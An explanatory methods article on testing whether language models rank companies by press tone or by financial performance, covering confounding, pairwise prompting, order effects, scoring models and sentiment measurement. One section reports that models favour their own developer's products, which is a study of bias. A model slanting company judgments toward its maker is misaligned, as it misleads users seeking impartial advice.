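# Do language models judge companies by their press or by their performance?

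## What the question is and why one correlation cannot answer it

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, judge companies when an investor asks which of two stocks to buy or a shopper asks for a brand of running shoe. Here, *company judgment* means any rating, ranking or choice between companies that a model gives in answer to a stated question. Such a judgment could reflect the tone of what journalists and internet users write about the companies, how well the companies perform, or little more than how often their names appear.

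Suppose a user asks a model which of two airlines is the better company. The first has spent a year in the news over cancelled flights and a lawsuit, but its margins have widened and it brings in more cash than before. The second gets warm coverage in newspapers and forums, but its profits have shrunk for three years. Picking the second might reflect its good press, and picking the first might reflect its stronger accounts, but the model may also have picked whichever airline appears more often in its training text. The word "better" is also ambiguous, since it may mean better service or better finances. Public opinion and financial standing can differ for real companies too. *Visualizing Public Opinion on X* (2025), which scored posts about 20 large companies, found poor sentiment towards Microsoft despite its high market value.

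### How a model comes to have a view of a company

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which can include news, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and company filings. If a company's name keeps appearing near words like "lawsuit" and "recall", the model becomes more likely to produce those words after the name. This can also affect its answer to a question about the company's merits, even though this training doesn't require it to give opinions. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto, 2024) suggests that models might score some firms more favourably because of the firms' past performance or their media coverage.

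A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it retains from training, stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is patchy for company results. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) asked models more than 197,000 questions about the revenue of US-listed companies in particular years, and counted answers within 10% of the true figure as correct. Llama-3-70B-Chat, an older Meta model, got 54.17% of companies right for 2017 and 6.32% for 1995. A model can hardly rank companies by figures it did not retain, but it may still have a loose impression, from prose it was trained on, that a firm does well.

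A model's training data also contain little or nothing from after a certain date, called the *training cutoff*. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists cutoffs of June 2024 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and January 2025 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people kept using both models well past those dates. A judgment from memory can reflect only the press and results from before the cutoff, so a researcher who compares it with this month's headlines is using text the model never had. Models may also know less about the last years before the cutoff. Shah and colleagues saw accuracy dip for 2021 and 2022, the latest years they tested, and left the reason open. One plausible reason is that people keep writing about a given year for several years afterwards, so less had been written about the latest years when the training data were collected.

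Dates before the cutoff have the opposite problem, because the model may have already seen the outcome it is asked to predict in training. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026), a study of LLM trading agents, addresses this by running every decision with and without company names and splitting the results at each model's cutoff.

After the first stage of training, developers tune the model on example answers and then, usually, on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, shows that this last step can change which company a model favours. He asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend one and then pick. In 26 categories, the brand picked most often differed from the brand named most often. For running shoes, models named Nike but picked Brooks. He then took three open models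 whose developers had published a copy after each training stage, gave every copy the same short list of brands, and compared the probabilities of the picked brand and the named one. Training on example answers changed little, but training on preferred answers raised the picked brand's share by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the preference data contained almost no brands. In 260,000 pairs for one of the models, the preferred answer named the picked brand three times and the rejected answer named it once.

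Parikh's questions concern consumer brands, so the result may not apply to questions about sound investments. He suspects that the preference comes from the other models used to judge which answers were better. Either way, some of a model's preference for a company can come from tuning on data that included neither news about the company nor its financial accounts. If that tuning happens to favour firms with good press, the model's ranking will correlate with press tone even though no article influenced it.

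Finally, a model may use *retrieval*, in which the system searches the web or a database when it receives a question and adds the pages it finds to the model's input. Those pages mostly come from sources outside the company. *How Large Language Models Source Brand Reputation Across Languages and Markets* (Zatuchin, 2026) analysed 167,551 citations in answers about 128 brands, and *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that 85.7% of cited addresses are ones the brand does not control. Retrieval also seems to change which companies are named. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) put 250 queries to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash without search and to Perplexity's sonar-pro with search. The two models without search agreed with each other on the most-named brand more often than either agreed with sonar-pro. However, the systems differ in more than retrieval, and the study claims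 no causal mechanism.

Giving a model web search does not guarantee that it will search. In Parikh's spot check, Claude Opus 5.5 had web search available for all 42 categories and never used it. *Who Gets Named* requested a live search on every call, but 7.4% of 2,400 answers contained no citation. The share was 22.8% for the OpenAI model.

### Three candidate drivers and their predictions

*Media tone* is how favourable news and online discussion of a company are, averaged over a stated period. *Fundamentals* are measures of a company's financial and operating performance, such as return on assets, margins, cash flow and growth. *Coverage volume* is how much people write about a company, whatever the tone. The table gives the ranking each driver would produce on its own.

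| Company | Media tone alone | Fundamentals alone | Coverage volume alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good press, strong results | High | High | High if coverage is heavy, low if light |
| Good press, weak results | High | Low | High if coverage is heavy, low if light |
| Bad press, strong results | Low | High | High if coverage is heavy, low if light |
| Bad press, weak results | Low | Low | High if coverage is heavy, low if light |

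When a company's press and results agree, we cannot tell whether a model is responding to tone or fundamentals, because both would lead to the same rating. Only *discordant companies*, whose tone and fundamentals point in opposite directions, provide evidence on this. Testing the effect of volume requires a different comparison, between two companies with similar tone and results, one of which gets much more coverage. Coverage varies enough between companies for volume to matter. *Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* (2026) collected 6.28 million headlines on about 250 large US firms from 2015 to 2025, most of them about a small number of those firms. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a claim from earlier work that models trained on financial news rate firms with a strong media presence more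 favourably. This claim is about the volume of coverage, though it is easy to misread as being about tone.

A real model's judgment of a company probably depends on both the tone of its coverage and its fundamentals. These are harder to separate for a model than for a human analyst with a spreadsheet, because a model without retrieval learned about the company's results only from text, including some of the same articles that carry the tone. The useful question is which feature of that text affects the judgment. If one article reports a company's record profits in a hostile tone and another reports a different company's loss in a friendly tone, a model that follows fundamentals should rate the profitable company higher.

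Asking a model what matters most in a company does not settle the question, because it can rank operations above publicity in principle and still rank actual companies by publicity. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how several models ranked six drivers of long-term company value, with 1 as the most important. Strategy and competitive position came first with an average rank of 1.15, and operational performance second with 2.17, close to the 1.67 and 2.36 from an earlier survey of people. Press and reputation were not among the six options.

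### Why a correlation with tone proves little

The obvious test is to have a model rank a few hundred companies, score the tone of their press and compute the correlation. A correlation of, say, 0.4 would not show that the model follows the press, because press and performance are themselves related. Good results tend to produce good press, and bad press can hurt results, as when a scandal drives customers away. Large companies also tend to have better results, better press and more coverage.

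A little algebra shows the size of the problem. Let $J$ be the model's judgment, $T$ media tone, $F$ fundamentals and $V$ coverage volume, each rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. Suppose the judgment is a weighted sum of the three plus noise that has nothing to do with any of them:

$$J = aT + bF + cV + e$$

The correlation between judgment and tone is then

$$r_{JT} = a + b\,r_{TF} + c\,r_{TV}$$

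where $r_{TF}$ is the correlation of tone with fundamentals and $r_{TV}$ that of tone with volume. The researcher wants $a$, the influence of tone itself, and has one equation with three unknown weights. Some invented numbers make this concrete. A model that responds only to tone, with $a = 0.4$, gives a correlation of 0.4. So does a model that ignores tone and responds only to fundamentals with $b = 0.8$, if tone and fundamentals correlate at 0.5. A model that responds only to volume with $c = 0.8$ gives 0.4 as well, if tone and volume correlate at 0.5.

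A correlation near zero can be just as misleading. Suppose heavily covered companies attract more criticism, so that $r_{TV}$ is −0.5, and the model responds to both tone ($a = 0.3$) and volume ($c = 0.6$). The two contributions cancel, so the correlation is exactly zero even though tone affects the model's judgment.

Measuring each model's correlation with fundamentals as well helps a good deal in distinguishing the models. In the first example, this correlation is 0.2 for the model that follows only tone and 0.8 for the model that follows only fundamentals. So the test needs an index of fundamentals and a measure of volume for the same companies in the same ranking.

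### Following tone and being wrong

A model that follows tone is not necessarily in error, because tone can carry information that the latest accounts do not yet contain, such as a product defect or a fraud inquiry. Nakagawa and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that firms with more negative words in their news had lower returns afterwards. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* cites Wu and colleagues, who found that the text of an earnings press release predicts the share-price reaction about as well as the earnings surprise does. Companies write their own press releases, so this is evidence about text in general more than about journalism. The overlap between tone and performance is also uneven. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026), which compared twelve sentiment models, found text sentiment most informative where earnings beat or missed expectations by the widest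 margins.

A model follows tone if the tone of a company's press coverage changes its answer, but whether that answer is wrong depends on what the user asked and on a measure of the outcome. If the user asks which firm had the higher return on assets last year, tone is irrelevant, and any influence from it is an error. If the user asks which firm will do better over the next three years, tone may be legitimate evidence. The error would then be giving tone too much weight, or counting the same fact twice, once from the accounts and again from coverage of the accounts.

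### Early work and the missing head-to-head test

Researchers found company preferences in language models before chatbots were common. Chuang and Yang (2022), in *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford*, tested BERT, an early model trained on Wikipedia and books, and FinBERT, a version trained on annual reports, analyst reports and transcripts of earnings calls. They gave each model the sentence "We should ___ the Microsoft stock", replacing "Microsoft" with the name of each of 2,653 US companies, and compared the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" in the blank. A model with no preference would have given "buy" a probability near 0.5 for each company. FinBERT's average was above 0.9. Both models gave "buy" a slightly lower probability for financial firms, by a little under one percentage point, and a higher one for materials firms, by about two points in BERT and one in FinBERT.

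The paper is dated, and both models are far simpler than current ones, but it shows that a model can have a preference whose cause is unknown. Its title comes from sentences about share prices, in which BERT completed Tesla's with "float" and Ford's with "collapse". *Trading the Twitter Sentiment with Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had described Tesla as a company with negative income and cash flow whose share price largely followed public sentiment, so enthusiastic press coverage might explain the difference. Neither model's training text consisted of newspapers, however, so any press tone would have had to reach them second-hand, for instance through Wikipedia articles that draw on the news. Chuang and Yang suggest that a name which often appears in negative contexts may pick up a negative association. They leave open whether market value or stock returns drive the preferences.

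No published study appears to have run that test, which would enter a media index and a fundamentals index together to explain the same model's ranking of companies. The closest is a manuscript by Żatuchin, under journal review, that covers twelve brands. *Who Gets Named* summarises it and reports a correlation of 0.056 between the quality of a brand's reputation and how often models recommended it. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which likely has a commercial interest in how models recommend brands. With twelve brands, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.6, which is compatible with a strong relation in either direction. The comparison also does not include company accounts.

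Some studies of share prices use news sentiment and fundamentals together. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* cites one by Choi and colleagues, who fed both, along with past prices, to neural networks to predict how a stock would move on the day of an earnings announcement. They were predicting the market's reaction, not a language model's opinion. There is little direct evidence about language models' opinions, and most of the relevant evidence comes from studies that measure or change one factor at a time.

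## Getting a ranking of companies from a model

Asking a model many short questions about two companies at a time is a better way to get a ranking than asking it to sort a list. A sorted list may depend on the order in which the companies were given, and it doesn't show how close any two of them were. To compare pairs, the researcher chooses the companies, settles on one question, asks it repeatedly about each pair in both orders, and converts the answers into scores that determine the ranking.

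### Choosing the companies

The list needs discordant companies and pairs that differ mainly in how much coverage they get. Comparing companies within the same industry also helps, since a 5% margin is good for a supermarket but poor for a software firm.

The number of questions grows quickly with the length of the list, because $n$ companies form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making* (Dimino, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) used only 18 large US technology and media firms, which form 153 pairs. It compared each pair in both orders, on ten criteria, with two sentence templates, four advisory roles and three repeats, for a total of 73,440 answers per model. With 150 companies there are 11,175 pairs, and asking one question about each pair five times in each order takes 111,750 answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number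 of questions needed by using an algorithm to choose each new pair by how informative its answer was likely to be. This gave more accurate results than asking the same number of questions about random pairs.

### Choosing the question

Small changes in wording can change what the ranking measures, and only some questions ought to produce a ranking that follows fundamentals.

| Question | What a good answer depends on | Should the ranking follow fundamentals? |
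|---|---|---|
| Which company is better run? | Mostly operating results, compared with similar firms | Largely |
| Which is the better investment? | Future results and today's share price | In part, since a strong company can be overpriced |
| Which company is more admired? | Public opinion | Only as far as people admire good results |
| Which is the better company? | Whatever the model takes "better" to mean | Unclear |

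It is worth asking a model both which company is better run and which is more admired, using the same companies for each question. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the model probably isn't distinguishing management from reputation.

The question should also avoid naming the factor being tested. *Uncovering Representation Bias for Investment Decisions in Open-Source Large Language Models* asked Alibaba's Qwen models to pick the better investment, using several versions of the question. One version told the model to judge by financial fundamentals, and another by market sentiment and news. If the answers to the second version correlate with press tone, the model may simply be following the instruction to consider sentiment and news.

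Parikh's brand study shows how much a single verb can matter. Besides asking models to name a brand, and to recommend one and then pick, he asked them just to choose a brand, or just to recommend one. He compared the most common answer to each request with the most common answer to "name".

| Request | Answers matching the brand the model itself usually names | Categories, out of 42, in which the most common brand changed |
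|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

For airlines, the most common answer changed from Delta to Singapore Airlines, and for supermarkets from Walmart to Aldi. The first brand still appeared in 83% of the models' recommendation lists, but when it did, they picked it only 37% of the time, not much more than the 30% expected from a random draw.

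Changing the wording without changing the request made much less difference. Parikh tested two rewordings of the request for a recommendation on 14 of the models, and the most common brand stayed the same in 34 to 36 of 39 categories. The format mattered more, as dropping the instruction to reply with one name changed the most common brand in about three in ten categories for "choose" and "recommend".

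Models tend to name market leaders when asked only to name a brand, but often choose smaller, specialist brands when asked to pick one, so neither question reveals a single stable preference. Naming probably measures something close to familiarity, which makes it a poor question for ruling out the effect of coverage volume. The same is likely to hold for companies, so a ranking means little without the exact question that produced it.

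### Comparing pairs in both orders

Rating each company separately would take far fewer questions than comparing companies in pairs. But Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, note that models tend to use only a narrow part of a rating scale. Differences on their seven-point scales were often below a quarter of a point. A forced choice between two companies can separate them even when they would receive the same rating.

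However, the answer can depend on which company is listed first. Dimino and colleagues measured this as the probability that a model chooses a company when it is listed first, minus the probability when it is listed second. On a general question about which company was the better investment, the difference was about 72 percentage points for the version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 51 points for the version with 7 billion, and zero for the version with 14 billion.

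Even the largest version showed order effects on some questions. On a question about risk, it gave the first company an advantage of 28 points. When the prompt cast it as a conservative investment adviser and asked about growth, it gave the second company an advantage of 49 points. So a researcher can't check for order effects on one question and assume the result holds for the others.

These are small models from an old family, and newer models seem to do better on average. *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, had 15 models choose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve had little or no position preference, picking the first persuader in 45% to 58% of trials. The other three, Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models (V3.1 and V3.2), picked the second in 60% to 65.5%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position mattered most when the model valued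 the two options about equally. In a company ranking, order would then distort the results most among companies that the model rates about equally.

If the prompt calls the companies "Option A" and "Option B", a model may also favour the letter A, whether it comes first or second. *GYROval* (2026) describes earlier work that found this preference across 43 models even with the options in random order, and reports that telling a model about the random order doesn't remove it. Researchers can ask for the company's name instead, or attach random labels, as Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

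Researchers usually correct for order effects by asking each question in both orders and averaging the results. Suppose a model chooses company A over company B in 90% of trials when A comes first and in 60% when A comes second. The 75% average estimates the model's preference for A, and the 30-point gap is the order effect. The gap is worth reporting too, because the average alone can hide it. A model that always chose the first company would choose A in 100% of trials when A came first and in 0% when A came second, and readers could mistake the 50% average for a judgment that the companies were equal.

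### Reading probabilities instead of counting answers

With an open model, a researcher can read the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling many answers and counting them. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. *Uncovering Representation Bias* asked for stock tickers, the short codes that identify listed companies, and added up the log-probabilities of each ticker's tokens. If $\ell(i)$ is this sum for company $i$, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

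$$p(i) = \frac{e^{\ell(i)}}{e^{\ell(i)} + e^{\ell(j)}}$$

This formula has a weakness because tickers can split into different numbers of tokens. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a longer ticker can score lower for reasons unrelated to the company. Suppose the ticker for $i$ is one token with probability 0.3. The ticker for $j$ is two tokens, the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.5, which gives 0.2 for the whole ticker. The formula then gives $p(i) = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6$, which favours $i$. But if the researcher allows only these two tickers and takes the most probable token at each step, the model starts with the first token of $j$ and has to finish it, so the written answer is $j$.

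Dividing each sum by the number of tokens is a common correction, but it can favour long names whose later tokens are easy to predict. Parikh avoided some of this problem by comparing the same brand, such as "Singapore Airlines", under different questions or at different stages of training. He also combined common spellings of each name.

Probabilities can also differ from what the model writes. Parikh sampled picks from lists that the models had written and compared them with the probabilities. For most models and stages, the two were within a few points. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 after preference training, however, the recommended brand's share was 51% by probability but 36% in sampled picks. Researchers who use probabilities should check some of them against written answers. Many commercial models do not provide these probabilities, so researchers can only count their answers.

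### Turning choices into scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each company a score $s$ such that the difference between two scores determines how often one company beats the other:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

In the example above, A beats B 75% of the time, so $s_A - s_B = \ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. With many companies, software finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers usually set the average to zero. If B's score is 0.50 above C's, then A's score is 1.60 above C's, and the scores predict that A beats C about 83% of the time, even if nobody asked about A and C.

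Instead of averaging 90% and 60%, the researcher can handle the order effect by assuming that being first adds a fixed amount to the score difference. The two percentages correspond to score differences of 2.20 and 0.41. The preference for A is then 1.30, halfway between them, and the order effect is about 0.90 in each direction. Either method is defensible, but they give somewhat different distances between companies, so a study should use one throughout.

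When every company meets every other equally often, Bradley–Terry scores put the companies in the same order as their average win rates. *Uncovering Representation Bias* used a simple average of this kind. Bradley–Terry is more useful when some pairs are missing. Mazeika and colleagues used a related method, the Thurstonian model, which gives each option a mean and a variance, so the language model's judgment can be less settled about some options than others.

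Some choices may also be close to random. To allow for this, Chawla and colleagues add a share $\alpha$ of coin-flip answers:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

If 20% of answers are coin flips, a win rate of 75% corresponds to an 81% preference in the remaining answers.

All these methods assume that one score per company can describe a model's choices, which may be false. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to compare 500 possible states of the world and looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples. Chawla and colleagues applied a stricter test to seven open models. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, a single set of scores implies A beats C at least 80% of the time. The models violated this condition more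 often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. The items were jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, so it's unclear how often this happens with companies.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several internally consistent rankings. It could, for example, rank companies by profits in some answers and by reputation in others. The combined scores would then correlate with both fundamentals and tone, even though no single answer weighed both. One useful check is to fit the scores on some pairs and predict the model's choices on the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) required at least 85% accuracy on these unseen pairs before using the scores further, and all 28 of its fits passed.

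Even a score that fits well describes only the answers the model gives without further evidence. Lee and colleagues then tested whether such preferences persisted when the model was given contrary evidence.

### Repeats and test-retest checks

Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, reanalysed data from his group's earlier audits of brand recommendations to see how many repeats a study needs. His measure of reliability is the share of the variation in averaged results that comes from real differences between questions and models:

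$$G = \frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2/n}$$

Here $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance between combinations of model and question, $\sigma_r^2$ is the variance between repeated answers, and $n$ is the number of repeats. Across 250 different questions, $\sigma_c^2$ was 0.414 and $\sigma_r^2$ was 0.080, so reliability was 0.84 with one run and 0.96 with five. But when Google's Gemini was given five versions of one question about gifts, reliability at five runs was only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52, because the differences between versions were small compared with the random variation between answers.

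So no fixed number of repeats is right for every study. Żatuchin recommends a small pilot to estimate the two variances. Setting $G$ to 0.8 and rearranging gives $n = 4\sigma_r^2/\sigma_c^2$. By the same logic, a few repeats should be enough to separate companies that a model rates very differently, but many more are needed when the ratings are close. The rule should carry over to company rankings better than the figures do, because Żatuchin measured how many brands each answer named, not how it ranked them. Some results in the paper's first version came from synthetic data, and the figures here are from the corrected version.

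Detecting a change in one model's answers to one question takes even more runs. In Żatuchin's simulations, five runs per condition detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs. This applies to any experiment that tests whether changing a prompt changes the answer.

It is better to spread the repeats over several wordings with the same meaning, because repeating one sentence a thousand times only shows precisely how the model responds to that sentence. The researcher should also run the whole procedure again on another day and correlate the two rankings. Developers can change the software behind a model without changing its name, so the researcher should record the date, model version, settings and system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation) for each answer. The files for one of Żatuchin's own datasets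 don't include the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, and two of his manuscripts give different values for it.

Test-retest reliability also limits the correlations that later analysis can find. If two runs of the ranking correlate at 0.5, and the model's underlying judgment correlates with fundamentals at 0.6, the expected correlation in the data is $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.42, even with perfectly measured fundamentals. Parikh makes a similar allowance by splitting his runs in half. When the prompt used "name", a model's most common answer was the same in both halves 85% of the time. Changing "name" to "recommend" left only 57% of those answers the same, a figure that should be compared with 85% rather than 100%.

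### Refusals and web search

Models sometimes don't pick one company. In Parikh's two-turn version, 17% of replies were a list, a question or a refusal instead of a pick. When he asked in a single turn which brand the model would pick, without telling it to reply with one name, 58% of replies named no brand.

Dropping these replies is safe only if they are equally common for all companies. If a model avoids judging companies involved in a scandal, dropping its refusals removes the very companies needed for the test. The researcher should count refusals for each company and repeat some of the questions with "no preference" as an allowed answer. If a pair has a clear winner when the model must choose, but mostly gets "no preference" when that answer is allowed, the win is weak evidence of a judgment. The researcher should also handle technical failures separately. In one of Żatuchin's datasets,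 136 of 3,750 answers were empty, all of them from GPT-5.2, and he treated them as missing.

Web search should be off for one ranking, to test what the model learned in training, and on for another, which also tests what the search finds. A model may not search even when it can, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did in Parikh's spot check. It still moved away from the usual named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did. A researcher who had labelled its answers "with search" would have wrongly concluded that search makes no difference. Each answer therefore needs a record of whether the model searched and which pages it received.

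### The model's own developer

A model may favour the company that made it. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, while other laboratories' models recommended it in 15%. The preference did not extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other laboratories' models did.

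Lehr and colleagues found that a model's preference can depend on the identity its prompt gives it. They gave models lists of positive and negative words and had them write one of two company names after each word. When the system prompt identified OpenAI's GPT-4o as ChatGPT, 98% of its answers favoured OpenAI over Google. When the prompt identified it as the rival model, the figure was 10%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share favouring Google over OpenAI fell from 85% to 44%. Word association doesn't directly test how a model judges a company's merits, and newer models have replaced both. In a further experiment, though, the models also rated software and job candidates more favourably when these had a connection to the identity in the prompt. Telling the models to be neutral barely changed this.

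How a researcher accesses the model can also hide the effect. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o favoured the name GPT over Gemini in 98% of its answers. Through OpenAI's API, with no system prompt to identify the model, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Most research uses APIs, so the rankings of technology companies it produces may differ from those that website users would get.

It is safest to leave a model's developer out of that model's main ranking and report its position separately, next to the position that models from other laboratories give it. Otherwise Alphabet, Google's parent company, could rank highly in Gemini's answers for reasons unrelated to either its press or its profits. The same applies to a developer's close partners, such as Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic.

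## Measuring press tone and company performance

To test whether a language model ranks companies by their press or their performance, a researcher needs to measure both the tone of each company's coverage and its results. But a tone score may mostly reflect the vocabulary of the company's industry, and a profit figure may mostly reflect the company's size.

### Counting positive and negative words

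The simplest way to score tone is to count words from a fixed list, called a dictionary. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, built the best-known one for finance. They examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of US companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2008. Their lists contain 2,337 words that are usually negative in a financial text and 353 that are usually positive. If a text has $W$ words, of which $N$ are negative and $P$ are positive, two common scores are

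$$\text{negativity} = \frac{N}{W} \qquad\qquad \text{net tone} = \frac{P - N}{W}$$

For example, the sentence "The airline reported a loss after litigation and an impairment, but its new routes were profitable" has 16 words. "Loss", "litigation" and "impairment" are on the negative list and "profitable" is on the positive one, so negativity is 3/16, or about 19%, and net tone is −2/16, or −0.125. The sentence is very negative compared with the annual reports, which averaged 1.39% negative words, but a usable score needs many articles.

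Loughran and McDonald account for negation only with positive words. They check whether one of six words, such as "not" or "never", appears within the three words before a positive word. They reason that companies often write "did not benefit" but rarely "not downgraded".

Earlier studies used a general-purpose list of negative words from Harvard. Tetlock, Saar-Tsechansky and Macskassy (2008), in *More Than Words*, used it to measure the tone of news about large US companies. Their example is a sentence from a 1999 story in which a consumer advocate accuses Microsoft of "pricing abuse". Five of its 29 words are on the list (alleged, abuse, worse, sternly and antitrust), which put the sentence in the top 1% for negativity.

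The list works well on that sentence but badly on routine business prose. Four of the eight words in "The board approved the tax and capital costs" are on the Harvard negative list (board, tax, capital and costs), but none is on the finance list. Loughran and McDonald estimate that 73.8% of the Harvard list's negative counts in annual reports come from words that aren't normally negative in finance.

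These errors can also affect some industries more than others. The word "mine" made up over a quarter of the negative words in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, and "cancer" is among the most common negative words in reports by drug companies. A researcher using the Harvard list might therefore conclude that a model ignores bad press about mining firms, even though those firms had none.

Even the finance list has only a faint connection with share prices. The correlation between a report's negativity and the company's return over the days after filing was −0.021, against −0.004 for the Harvard list. Loughran and McDonald also tried giving rare words more weight. The weight of word $i$ in document $j$ is

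$$w_{ij} = \frac{1 + \log(tf_{ij})}{1 + \log(a_j)} \, \log\frac{D}{df_i}$$

where $tf_{ij}$ is how often the word occurs in the document, $a_j$ is the document's average word count, $D$ is the number of documents and $df_i$ is the number that contain the word. "Loss" appears in more than 90% of the reports, so the last factor is only about 0.1. For "aggravates", which appears ten times in the whole collection, it is about 8. With these weights, the two lists generally gave similar results.

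A study should state which version of the dictionary it used, because the compilers add and remove words. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* (2024) marks each change with its year. It also notes that the general dictionary underlying the lists leaves out British English, so anyone scoring British newspapers should check for missing spellings. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that the negative words on the list have become less negative over time in annual reports.

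Companies may also choose their words to suit the word lists used to measure tone. *Familiar Signal, New Context* (Ao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two share-trading strategies based on the sentiment of earnings calls. The one that scored calls with a language model returned 8.4% a year, and the one that used a word list returned 4.2%. The researchers attribute the word list's recent decline partly to companies adjusting their language to suit the algorithms. S&P Global, which published the study, sells the data behind it. Journalists have no such reason to avoid listed words, so this is more of a problem for press releases and earnings calls than for news.

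### Commercial news scores

Researchers can also buy tone scores. RavenPack, one of the main suppliers, uses over 40,000 sources, according to *Ravenpack*, a page from WRDS, the Wharton data service that distributes the scores. One RavenPack product gives each of around 36,000 companies a daily score between −1 and 1. WatersTechnology's *FactSet Incorporates RavenPack Sentiment Indicators to Meet Buy-Side Demand* explains that this score combines news articles with social media posts. Researchers therefore can't use it to tell whether a model follows newspapers or forums unless they separate the sources in the underlying records.

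Those records include a relevance score from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means the story mentions the company once in passing, and 100 means the company plays a leading part in it, according to O'Reilly's *5.B Industry-Level Sentiment Data*. Researchers usually keep only stories with high relevance. They can also use RavenPack's data on similar events to avoid counting one event many times.

Changing data versions mid-study can create a false trend. WRDS lists one version as covering more than 110,000 companies and 6,895 event types, and an older one as covering about 34,000 companies and 2,064 event types. A company's coverage could also appear to grow only because the supplier started tracking more sources. The scoring method is proprietary, so outsiders can't fully check it.

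### Scoring the stance toward one company

A headline such as "Northair gains customers as Southair cancels flights" is good news for Northair and bad news for Southair, so no single score can be right for both airlines. A *stance model* takes a headline and a company's name and estimates the probabilities that the headline is favourable, unfavourable or neutral toward that company.

*Quantitative Analysis of Media Bias and Stock Price Dynamics* subtracts the unfavourable probability from the favourable one and averages over the $n_{it}$ headlines about company $i$ on day $t$:

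$$T_{it} = \frac{1}{n_{it}} \sum_{a=1}^{n_{it}} \left(p_a^{+} - p_a^{-}\right)$$

If the model gives Northair probabilities of 0.70 favourable and 0.10 unfavourable, the headline scores +0.60. For Southair, 0.05 and 0.85 would give −0.80.

The study kept 26 of the most heavily covered companies, searched for headlines containing their names or stock tickers, and removed duplicates, which left 695,731 headlines. Many were irrelevant, since "apple" also appears in recipes and banks put their names on stadiums. A classifier then picked out the 90,579 headlines (13%) about important corporate events, such as earnings, layoffs and lawsuits.

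In a test set of 187 headlines, the classifier kept 81% of the relevant headlines, and 92% of the headlines it kept were relevant. The share of kept headlines that are relevant is probably lower in the full collection, because relevant headlines are rarer there than in the test set.

A study of language models should copy the stance scores but probably not the whole filter. The filter selects for corporate events, so it removes product reviews and complaints about service, which may shape a model's opinion of a company. The earlier study also dropped companies that often had 3,000 headlines or fewer in a year, so that each remaining company had a continuous series. A test of coverage volume needs the dropped companies, and it can average their tone over several years instead of days because a ranking needs only one tone score per company.

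Average tone can also hide disagreement between headlines. A company with ten glowing headlines and ten hostile ones scores about the same as one with twenty neutral headlines. Reporting the spread as well as the mean would distinguish the two companies.

### Social media and coverage volume

Social media needs its own index, partly because the tools for news work less well on it. In their 2021 review, *Textual Analysis in Finance*, Loughran and McDonald warn that finance word lists were not designed for the slang, symbols and sarcasm of tweets.

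Much of the text may not express an opinion. Aravinthakshan, Srivastava and Nandwani (2026), in *Human Agreement and Return Association Are Not Interchangeable Criteria*, studied 70,500 messages on X about companies facing shareholder lawsuits. They classed 17.6% as spam, and another 12,901 messages were from law firms looking for clients. Under US law, the first investor to sue must publish a notice inviting others to come forward, so every case produces a burst of these announcements. Companies not facing such lawsuits probably attract fewer of these messages, but a study of any company should remove them before averaging tone.

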